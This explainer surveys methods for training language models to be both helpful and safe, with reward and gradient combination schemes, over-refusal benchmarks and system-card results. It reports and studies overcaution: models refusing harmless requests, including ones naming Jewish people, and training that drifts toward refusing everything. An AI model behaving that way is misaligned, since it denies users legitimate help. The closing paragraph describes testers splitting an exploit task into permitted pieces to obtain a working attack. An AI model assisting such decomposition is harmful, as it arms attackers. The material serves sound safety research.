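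A reasonable defence of the filter is that some replies to a risky request are better than the rest on both scores, such as a refusal that suggests asking a mutual acquaintance to pass on a message. These replies survive the filter, so training concentrates on them instead of favouring either a bare refusal or a full answer. This should work well if the policy produces such replies often enough. If it doesn't, the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness on the hardest requests will depend on the starting model and on what the policy learns from other prompts.

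The direct evidence that models learn less from mixed responses comes from tool calling. Liu, Liu and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt by the ratio above, then trained one model on the more consistent half and another on the less consistent half. The first model reached 61.8% accuracy and the second 60.7%, compared with 61.6% for GDPO on all the responses. These differences are small, since accuracy typically varied by about two points between runs of the main experiment with the same model. The conflict was also between correct tool calls and longer reasoning, which has little in common with the conflict over a dangerous request.

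They also tracked the conflict ratio, the share of responses whose advantages have opposite signs. On tool calling, it was often high early in training and then fell, but on helpfulness and safety the conflicts persisted throughout. They attribute this to a lasting tension between helpfulness and safety. Tension probably contributes, but two unrelated scores would have opposite signs about half the time by chance, so persistent conflict alone doesn't show that the objectives oppose each other.

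#### GD²PO's results

To train for helpfulness and safety, the researchers used ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They scored the policies on held-out Alpaca prompts, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using the same reward models as in training. The overall score averages helpfulness and harmlessness across the three sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.425 | 5.756 |
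| GDPO | 5.600 | 5.760 |
| GD²PO, soft filter | 5.667 | 5.779 |
| GD²PO, hard filter | 5.703 | 5.808 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, separate normalisation accounts for more than half of the improvement over GRPO, and the hard filter accounts for the rest. With the Llama model, GDPO scored almost the same as GRPO. The researchers report these scores without error bars, so it is hard to know how far to trust the smaller differences.

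The gains also vary across the test sets. When GD²PO with the hard filter replaced GRPO, the Qwen model's average score rose by 0.50 on Alpaca, 0.25 on HH-RLHF and only 0.08 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many prompts are risky. One would expect this pattern from a method that learns mainly where the two rewards agree, although scores on PKU-SafeRLHF were already higher and may have had less room to rise. Helpfulness and harmlessness both improved on all three sets.

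### Gradients that agree and gradients that conflict

Another group of methods keeps the rewards separate for one stage longer. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model. It points in the direction that would improve an objective fastest, and its magnitude is the rate of improvement in that direction. An algorithm can compute one gradient for helpfulness and one for safety, and measure the angle between them before combining them.

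The cosine of that angle is

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_h \cdot g_s}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_s\|}$$

A small step along one objective's gradient also improves the other objective if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees (a positive cosine), and makes it worse if the angle is more than 90 degrees.

For example, in a model with only two weights, a helpfulness gradient of (2, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1) conflict because the angle between them is 135 degrees. The table shows how several rules would combine them. The last two columns give the immediate change in each objective per unit of learning rate. The steps differ in length, so the relevant comparison is the balance between those two columns.

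| Rule | Combined step | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| Projection, equal standing | (1, 2) | +2 | +1 |
| Projection, safety first | (0, 2) | 0 | +2 |
| Minimum norm | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.29 | +0.21 |

Projection removes the part of a gradient that conflicts with the other objective. If the helpfulness gradient is (2, 0) and the safety gradient is (-1, 1), projection changes the helpfulness gradient to (1, 1), which is at right angles to the original safety gradient. It changes the safety gradient to (0, 1), which is at right angles to the original helpfulness gradient. Adding the two results gives (1, 2). If safety has priority, only the helpfulness gradient changes. When the original gradients don't conflict, projection leaves both unchanged.

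#### The minimum-norm step

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector that it can make by averaging the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha_h + \alpha_s = 1,\;\; \alpha_h,\,\alpha_s \ge 0} \big\| \alpha_h g_h + \alpha_s g_s \big\|^2$$

In the example, $\alpha_h$ is 0.4. If the combined gradient is not zero, moving along it improves both objectives, and by equal amounts as long as both have some weight. If it is zero, no direction improves both, and training has reached a Pareto-stationary point. A Pareto-stationary policy can still be undesirable. For example, MGDA could stop at a policy that refuses everything, because its safety may already be at its maximum and any step towards helpfulness would lower it.

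Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, object to requiring equal improvements because this holds back an objective that is far behind when the other is nearly finished. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ and then solves the same problem. Each objective then improves in proportion to its gradient's length raised to $p$, so the objective with the longer gradient improves more. They treat a long gradient as a sign that an objective has room to improve, although a reward with a larger scale would also produce one.

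With two objectives and $p = 1$, the rescaled gradients have equal length, so their shortest weighted average is always their midpoint. GAPO therefore gives each gradient half the weight, and there is no need to solve the minimisation. A variant called P-GAPO lets the developer choose the weight of each rescaled gradient.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and scored it with the same two models. These are the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed:

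| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Safe RLHF barely changed harmlessness, but the comparison is a little unfair. The limit on average cost was zero, and the starting model already met it with an average cost of −1.78. The multiplier therefore fell and training concentrated on helpfulness, as intended when a policy meets the constraint. A stricter limit would have been a better test.

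P-GAPO had a smaller advantage over ordinary weighted sums. It usually did better when the weights on the two objectives were 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse when one objective had a weight of 0.8. Both approaches clearly beat averaging specialised models.

#### Avoiding the separate gradients

Computing a separate gradient for each reward takes time and memory. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes PAMA, a method that calculates the weights from advantages instead. PAMA first replaces every negative advantage with zero, so training reinforces good responses but never directly discourages bad ones. It then minimises an upper bound on the minimum-norm problem. The solution is the smallest advantage, which is zero if any advantage is zero.

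For a single response, this rule works much like GD²PO's hard filter. If a response is above average on helpfulness but below average on safety, its advantages might be 1.2 and 0, and it contributes nothing to the policy update. If its advantages were 1.2 and 0.3, it would count as 0.3. Unlike GD²PO, PAMA also ignores responses that are below average on both objectives, which seems a waste when one of the aims is to avoid harm.

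He and Maghsudi calculate that with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, combining gradients takes about a trillion operations and PAMA takes ten. That comparison covers only the calculation of the weights. Sampling, scoring and updating the model take far more than ten operations under any method. Researchers have since used projection on a 4-billion-parameter model without trouble, although He and Maghsudi call methods such as projection computationally infeasible for large language models. PAMA still needs little computation, and He and Maghsudi trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. In eight runs with the 125-million-parameter GPT-2, rewarded for positive sentiment and length, PAMA did better on both than a fixed weighted sum.

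### ORPG and gradients that already agree

Projection acts only when gradients conflict. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORPG* that adding gradients can also go wrong when they agree, because a large gradient dominates the sum. Their September 2026 method has one rule for gradients that conflict and another for gradients that agree.

For compatible gradients, let $n_h$ and $n_s$ be their lengths, and $u_h$ and $u_s$ the same gradients shrunk to a length of 1. The plain sum is $n_h u_h + n_s u_s$. ORPG computes a second direction in which the lengths count for less:

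$$v = \sqrt{n_h}\,u_h + \sqrt{n_s}\,u_s$$

The rule rescales $v$ to the length of the plain sum, mixes a little of it into the sum, and rescales the result to that same length. The share of $v$ in the mixture is a quarter of the cosine, so it never exceeds 25%. Because the length stays fixed, the rule changes only the direction of the step.

Suppose the helpfulness gradient is four times as long as the safety gradient and the cosine between them is 0.6. In the plain sum, the two directions contribute in a ratio of 4 to 1. In $v$ the ratio is 2 to 1, and $v$ makes up 15% of the mixture, so the final ratio is about 3.5 to 1. This correction is small, but the algorithm repeats it at every update.

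ORPG uses projection when gradients conflict. It gives helpfulness and safety equal priority, but in mathematics it projects only the length gradient, to protect correctness.

#### The helpfulness and safety results

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Alpaca prompts, running each method three times. They averaged the scores over the same three sources of test prompts as the GD²PO experiments. The models that produced these scores also supplied the training rewards.

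| Method | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD²PO, hard filter | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, conflict rule only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Separate gradients, compatible rule only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG, both rules | 5.589 | 6.904 |

ORPG improved on GRPO by about half a point on each score. GD²PO no longer led GDPO here. It scored slightly lower on usefulness, and its lead on harmlessness was smaller than GDPO's variation between runs. This result and the small gain on Llama make the benefit of filtering look doubtful.

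The compatible rule produced most of ORPG's improvement, which is consistent with how rarely the helpfulness and safety gradients conflicted during training. They never conflicted in the first 66 of the 100 steps in any version tested. After that, conflicts appeared only with the compatible rule, and ORPG projected about 19% of the gradient pairs in the last third of training. The plain sum and the version with only the conflict rule had no conflicts, so they were the same method in practice, and the small gap between their scores shows how much results can differ by chance.

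Liu, Liu and colleagues found persistent conflict while training on the same kind of prompts, which seems to contradict this result, but they counted individual responses, whereas a gradient adds up the effects of many. One reply may be more helpful and less safe than others in the batch while the combined gradient still improves both qualities, for example by making the writing clearer and more careful. The training prompts also matter, since Alpaca consists mostly of everyday instructions, and a batch of requests for weapons or private addresses might well produce conflicting gradients from the start.

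The plain sum of separate gradients already beat GRPO by 0.28 on harmlessness. In principle, adding two gradients gives the same result as adding the advantages first, so the difference must come from other details, such as applying PPO's limit on probability changes to each objective separately, or dividing both sets of advantages by one shared scale. The shared scale also avoids GDPO's problem with tiny safety differences, because a reward that hardly varies still has little influence.

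All the methods in the main comparison weighted the two rewards equally, and Fang and colleagues didn't try other fixed weights. A different fixed ratio might have produced some of ORPG's gain, but probably not all of it, because changing a fixed weight usually improves one score and lowers the other, while ORPG improved both.

#### The mathematics results

In mathematics, ORPG raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% while shortening answers by 19%. GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO shortened them much more, but accuracy fell to between 59% and 61%. The rules for combining gradients account for little of this difference, because the plain sum of separate gradients reached 66.0%. All the ORPG versions compared lengths only among correct answers, so wrong answers got no reward for being short. The other three methods used the ordinary length reward. The result is therefore better evidence for conditional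 rewards than for gradient methods.

### Resolving conflicts without reward models

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its method, RACO, takes pairs of responses labelled once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and computes a separate DPO loss and gradient for each set of labels. It needs no reward models or new responses.

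The developer chooses weights for the objectives, which give a weighted gradient $g_0$. RACO then adds a correction whose length is a fixed fraction of the length of $g_0$. RACO builds on an earlier algorithm, conflict-averse gradient descent, which chooses the correction that most helps whichever objective would improve least. In practice, that algorithm often overcorrected towards the objective with the lower weight. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it. If the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the algorithm proposes shares of 0.3 and 0.7, RACO uses 0.3 and 0.2, so the first objective accounts for 60% of the correction instead of 30%.

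Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO's training settles is also a stationary point of the plain weighted loss. So the method isn't designed to find trade-offs that a weighted loss can't reach. Its advantage must come from taking a better path to a stationary point, or from ending at a better one when there are several, as is common in neural networks.

One experiment used pairs of summaries labeled for quality and conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one. When the two objectives had unequal weights, RACO improved both, while the two comparison methods generally improved the objective with the higher weight and worsened the other.

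In the safety experiments, the researchers trained four versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with about 4 billion parameters and compared RACO with the same two other methods. GPT-5.1 judged the responses, giving priority to harmlessness. With a training weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's win rates in the eight comparisons ranged from 53% to 77%. At equal weights they ranged from 47% to 71%, and at a helpfulness weight of 0.2 RACO lost some comparisons more clearly. The researchers explain that, at this weight, the other methods became more harmless by giving up a lot of helpfulness, which this judge would hardly penalise. They also tuned the size of RACO's correction for each model family, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8, so developers who use the method have an extra setting to tune.

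### One update with changing weights

All these methods finish by moving the model's weights in one direction. For two rewards, Fang and colleagues write ORPG's direction at step $k$ as

$$g^{(k)} = \omega_h^{(k)}\, g_h^{(k)} + \omega_s^{(k)}\, g_s^{(k)}$$

In the projection example, the combined step (1, 2) equals 1.5 times the helpfulness gradient plus 2 times the safety gradient. If safety has priority, the weights are 1 and 2. The algorithm recalculates the weights from the current gradients at every update. The other methods also change their weights, but they set them in different ways and require different amounts of computation.

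| Method | What sets the weights | Extra work per update |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | The spread of each reward among the responses to a prompt | A little arithmetic |
| GD²PO | The same, with a weight of zero for mixed responses | A little arithmetic |
| PAMA | The smallest advantage | A little arithmetic |
| GAPO | The length and angle of the gradients | One gradient per reward, for the last layer only |
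| ORPG | The length and angle of the gradients | One full gradient per reward |
| RACO | The developer's weights, plus a correction for conflict | One full gradient per set of labels |

Dynamic reward weighting, another method from 2025, adjusts the weights in the reward itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues change the weights according to progress towards the Pareto front or how strongly each reward influences the gradient.

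Memory is the main obstacle to computing full gradients. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 gigabytes, and ORPG must hold two. GAPO saves memory by using only the last layer's gradients, but two objectives could agree in that layer and conflict elsewhere in the network, so GAPO's guarantee of improving both no longer strictly applies.

The extra time is harder to judge because Fang and colleagues give no timings for GRPO on the same task. ORPG's mathematics run took 21.9 hours on eight H200 processors. An average step took 789 seconds, including 474 for updating the policy and 211 for generating responses, but the share due to the second gradient is unknown. RACO saves time by not generating responses during training, but it can't learn from the policy's own new mistakes.

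The multiplier in Safe RLHF is also a changing weight, but it rises or falls to meet a limit that people have set. In GDPO, GAPO and ORPG, the weights also respond to the spread of the scores or the shape of the gradients, which depend on the reward models and the training prompts. If developers replaced the safety model with one that scored more erratically, the balance between helpfulness and safety could shift without anyone choosing to change it.

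## Where helpfulness and safety trade off

The methods described so far all try to manage a conflict between helpfulness and safety. But a policy can become safer and less helpful for several reasons, and developers can do more about some of them than others. Three possible causes are:

- Full help is harmful. Some people who ask for a former colleague's address want to harass that colleague, and the reply that best serves an innocent user would serve them just as well.
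- Refusing is an easy way to score as safe. A policy may learn to decline anything that resembles a dangerous request, such as a question about how to contact a company's press office.
- One objective crowds out another. Training may keep raising the reward that is easiest to improve while a harder one falls, even though some other policy would do well on both.

The helpfulness score drops in all three cases, so developers need other evidence to tell them apart:

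| Cause | Evidence for it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Full help is harmful | Even replies written by experts can't score highly on both | Partial answers, or knowing more about the user |
| Refusing is easy | The policy refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Better training examples and rewards |
| Crowding out | An objective falls in joint training but not when trained alone | Different weights, or another way of combining the rewards |

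### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request the model could have answered safely. Researchers test for it with harmless questions that sound dangerous. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

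XSTest mixes such questions with unsafe ones, while OR-Bench tests over-refusal with borderline prompts that look unsafe but aren't. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both benchmarks, and two others about demographic groups, on 21 models whose weights anyone can download. Language models acting as judges sorted each reply into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The researchers then calculated two rates:

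$$\text{Over-refusal} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign prompt}), \qquad \text{Harmful compliance} = P(\text{unsafe reply} \mid \text{toxic prompt})$$

These are the results for five of the models on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
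| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The over-refusal rate or the harmful compliance rate alone can make a bad model look good. DeepSeek-R1-7B has the lowest over-refusal rate in the table but gave unsafe replies to almost a third of the toxic prompts. A model that refused everything would have no harmful compliance, but it would also refuse every harmless prompt. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still often complied with toxic ones, so frequent refusals don't guarantee safety.

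Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance than Llama-3-8B, so Llama's extra refusals weren't necessary for safety on these prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges largely agreed about over-refusal but often disagreed about harmful compliance, so the small differences in harmful compliance mean little.

Across all 21 models, refusal rate and harmful compliance rate had a correlation of −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to its harmful compliance. But with so few models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to +0.40. It also doesn't show that an individual model has no trade-off. Models that are better at recognising harm tend to do better on both rates, which would produce a positive correlation between models. That could cancel out a negative correlation within each model.

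### Why models refuse too much

Kim and Kim trace some false refusals to the responses in safety-training data, which they divide into a stock refusal and a rationale that explains it. They found that the stock refusals led models to rely on superficial cues. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a comparable level. This is probably because much the same stock sentence follows every harmful prompt, so the model can predict it from a few alarming words, but has to take in more of the request to predict the rationale. Gaps in the training examples can also cause false refusals, as in Mu and colleagues' early run at OpenAI.

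Models can also refuse harmless prompts because they name a group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't give a response that someone might find discriminatory. Chehbouni and colleagues found that group names are used unevenly in HH-RLHF, which could teach a model this habit.

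### Do newer models improve on both?

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports both kinds of error. Anthropic tested the model with single prompts in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. It ran the tests through the API without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), and again with the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai.

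| Model | Harmless replies, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 was as safe as Fable 5 and refused fewer harmless requests. Through the API, it refused no harmless requests but was the least safe of the four.

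Most of the safety gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one example, it declined to give a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic graded these replies strictly, even though many of them discouraged drug use. Someone who works in harm reduction might approve of such a reply, so part of the measured loss of safety depends on what Anthropic counts as unsafe. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had found that Opus 5's replies on harm reduction were sometimes longer and more detailed than it wanted.

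The system prompt made all four models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, harmful replies fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while over-refusal rose from zero to 0.34%. The weights are the same in both tests, so this trade-off occurs within a single model, and a comparison between models could miss it. The size of the trade-off depends on what users ask. If they sent 100 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, the system prompt would cause about seven unnecessary refusals for each harmful reply it prevented.

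Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers that block risky requests in production. It set the cybersecurity classifiers with a wide safety margin and expects them to keep blocking some harmless work. Cybersecurity users will therefore get more unnecessary refusals than the table shows.

Results can also differ by task. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless requests more often.

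OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a clearer improvement. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 for its level of helpfulness on legitimate ones, which OpenAI calls a Pareto improvement. It was also less likely to add unnecessary or judgemental caveats. OpenAI's safety benchmarks use difficult conversations based on real use, built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Choosing prompts this way can exaggerate a new model's improvement. For example, if two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on different ones, the newer model will look far better on a test made only from the older model's failures.

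### When one objective crowds out another

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study training that improves some objectives while others get worse. They begin with one small step of training on a combined score $R$. If $p$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the size of the step, the new policy is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta R(x,y)}$$

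This is the earlier formula for the best penalised policy, with the current policy as the starting point and $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. When $\eta$ is small, each response's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its combined score is above or below the average. The average of any single reward $r_m$ then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r_m] \;=\; \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y}(r_m, R)\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

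The covariance is the average of $r_m R$ minus the product of the averages of $r_m$ and $R$, calculated over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It is positive if responses with a higher combined score $R$ also tend to score higher on $r_m$. The last term is negligible for small steps, so a small step improves an objective if its covariance with the combined score is positive and worsens it if the covariance is negative. Lu and Jiang call this the covariance law.

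#### A two-response example

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that chooses between two responses. Suppose the policy is equally likely to refuse the request for a colleague's address or answer it in full. With the earlier scores, the refusal gets 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and the full answer gets 0.9 and 0.1. Their equal-weight sums are 0.55 and 0.50.

If $q$ is the probability of refusing, the covariance of helpfulness with the combined score is

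$$q(1-q)\,(0.9-0.1)\,(0.50-0.55) = 0.25 \times 0.8 \times (-0.05) = -0.01$$

With $\eta = 1$, the law predicts that average helpfulness will fall by 0.01 in the first step. The exact calculation agrees. The odds of refusing rise by a factor of $e^{0.05}$, which takes the probability from 50% to 51.2% and average helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.49. Repeating the step gives:

| Steps | Refusals | Helpfulness | Safety | Combined score | Covariance for helpfulness |
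|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 | −0.0100 |
| 20 | 73% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.537 | −0.0079 |
| 60 | 95% | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.548 | −0.0018 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.550 | −0.0003 |

The combined score hardly changes, but helpfulness falls by almost four-fifths. By the end, the covariance is close to zero because the policy has almost stopped giving full answers, which leaves little variation to act on.

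For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h, R) = w \operatorname{Var}(h) + (1-w)\operatorname{Cov}(h, s)$$

In the example, these are +0.08 and −0.09, so the conflict with safety lowers helpfulness slightly more than the helpfulness objective raises it. Raising $w$ above 0.53 would make the sum positive, and the policy would drift towards full answers instead.

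The sign also depends on which responses the policy currently produces. Suppose it produces a third, useless and harmful response as often as the other two, and this response scores zero on everything. The covariance for helpfulness is then about +0.05, because the other two responses are more helpful and have higher combined scores. Helpfulness and safety would improve together until the policy had mostly stopped giving the bad response, and then they would conflict. Lu and Jiang note that, for this reason, an objective can improve early in training and decline later.

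#### The nine-algorithm study

Lu and Jiang then tested nine algorithms for combining objectives, using six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the algorithms, including a plain weighted sum, a Lagrangian method and PAMA, combine rewards. The other four, including MGDA, combine gradients.

The most thorough tests used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A response could earn one reward for a correct answer, another for setting out its steps clearly, and a third for being shorter than the average training response so far. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective improved while another fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range.

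The nine algorithms and the study's own method, COVER, were tested on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on two versions of Qwen2.5, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives under the same training procedure. Results also varied among larger models, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

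Accuracy might have fallen simply because reinforcement learning is unstable, so Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone:

| Rewards | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 tokens |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 tokens |

More than half of the fall came from training on the objectives together, which is good evidence of crowding out. But part of this interference comes from a badly designed reward for brevity. Its threshold drops as responses get shorter, so the policy can keep earning the reward by writing less and less. On a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, which is too short to be useful, and the share of the reference summary they covered fell sharply.

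The gradients for the MATH-500 objectives mostly did not conflict, so projection would have had little to correct.

The covariance law didn't predict every decline either. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, and it did fall slightly. But on MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts and still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang point out that the law covers only a single step. Many steps with positive covariance should still add up to an improvement, though, so the idealised step must leave something out. It treats every response's probability as separately adjustable, while a real network changes related responses together. Learning to be brief on easy problems may also make it brief on hard ones that need more work.

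One analysis suggests that some models are more vulnerable because training stalls near a poor solution that favours the easy objectives. It also implies that this is more likely when a model rarely produces the best response initially.

#### What COVER repaired

COVER starts with equal weights and tracks the covariance between each objective's reward and how strongly training reinforces each response. It raises an objective's weight when that covariance falls below a target, and it never lowers a weight.

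With the highest target tested on MATH-500, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced the drop from peak accuracy (0.149 to 0.101), but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. On a programming task, COVER reduced the drop in the share of working programs from 0.141 to 0.090. It did not prevent the collapse in summarisation, and it was less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model.

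The MATH-500 gain may have little to do with measuring covariance. Targets within the covariance's usual range made almost no difference. The targets that worked were so high that the covariance never reached them, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total weight. A fixed schedule that gradually raised this weight might have worked just as well.

#### Weak evidence about harmlessness

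Lu and Jiang included PKU-SafeRLHF among their six datasets, but we can learn little from the results about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, so a polite guide to finding someone's private address would pass. The average harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training and stayed there. Their helpfulness reward was just a word count, capped at 120.

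This experiment exposes a weakness in COVER. When every response gets nearly the same score, the covariance is close to zero, whether the objective has been fully learned or neglected. COVER therefore raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from a third of the total to about 70%, although harmlessness could not improve further. In real safety training, COVER could do the same for a policy that had become harmless by refusing everything, which would make it harder to restore helpfulness.

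### Effects on reasoning ability

Lu and Jiang's results show that joint training can damage mathematical reasoning, but the competing objectives were brevity and clarity. Safety training might have a similar effect, for example if many short refusals taught a reasoning model to stop thinking early. Or it might not affect reasoning, since refusing a maths problem earns no reward. The direct test is to train the same model with and without safety data and compare the results on difficult problems.

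Comparisons between released models can't establish whether helpfulness and safety trade off. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests and refused harmless requests less often, but the two models may differ in many ways besides their safety training.

The Qwen team's comparison of a safety-only reward with a combined one was better controlled, although it measured general helpfulness with the reasoning mode turned off. The safety-only reward lowered the win rate by one percentage point, while the combined reward raised it slightly. The drop was small and appeared only when refusing was the easiest way to earn a high reward. A test of hard reasoning might give a different result.

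### How much of the conflict is avoidable?

GD²PO and ORPG raised both reward scores at once, and GPT-6 Astra did better on both measures in OpenAI's tests, so the methods and models they outperformed can't have been on the Pareto front. These findings, Kim and Kim's results, and the gap between Qwen and Llama support the view that poor training signals cause much of the conflict between helpfulness and safety.

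But better training can't remove all of it. Suppose that innocent and malicious users send some requests in exactly the same words, and that these make up a share $u$ of each group's requests. A policy that can only refuse or answer in full has to treat both groups alike on these requests. If it refuses a fraction $q$ of them, over-refusal is at least $uq$ and harmful compliance is at least $u(1-q)$. Adding the two gives

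$$\text{Over-refusal} + \text{Harmful compliance} \;\ge\; u$$

If $u$ is 20%, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever the reward or algorithm. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B's rates add up to less than 1%, which suggests that the benchmark contains few requests whose harm depends on who is asking. This is expected, because a benchmark needs a fixed label for each prompt. Good scores on such tests therefore show that a model has avoided needless refusals, but they reveal little about how it handles requests whose harm depends on the asker.

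Partial answers offer one way around this limit. A safe partial answer counts as neither an over-refusal nor harmful compliance, and OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages such replies. However, an innocent user still gets less than they asked for, which neither rate measures.

An assistant can also handle a conflict by finding out more about the user. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that some conflicts are structural, meaning that objectives which are usually compatible become incompatible in a particular case. In their example, a security expert asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities. A good assistant might ask whether the expert has authorisation, but a test that scores one reply at a time could mark that question down as unhelpful.

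Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty fully, and 27.2% did so at least in part. They present this as a demonstration, and their scoring rewards the behaviour they recommend, which partly explains the low figures. They also criticise weighted sums because a high helpfulness score can offset a serious safety violation. Multiplying the scores or applying a limit to each response would reduce that problem, but the model would still lack information about who is asking.

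A user can also lie about having authorisation, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Developers can judge users by something other than their claims. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions than Fable.

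Requests that are harmless individually can add up to something harmful. The testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests while trying to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw and writing a test for the fix. In four of the ten, they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone, so Fable 5.1 may have added little. But to prevent this completely, Fable 5.1 would have to refuse a lot of ordinary defensive work.

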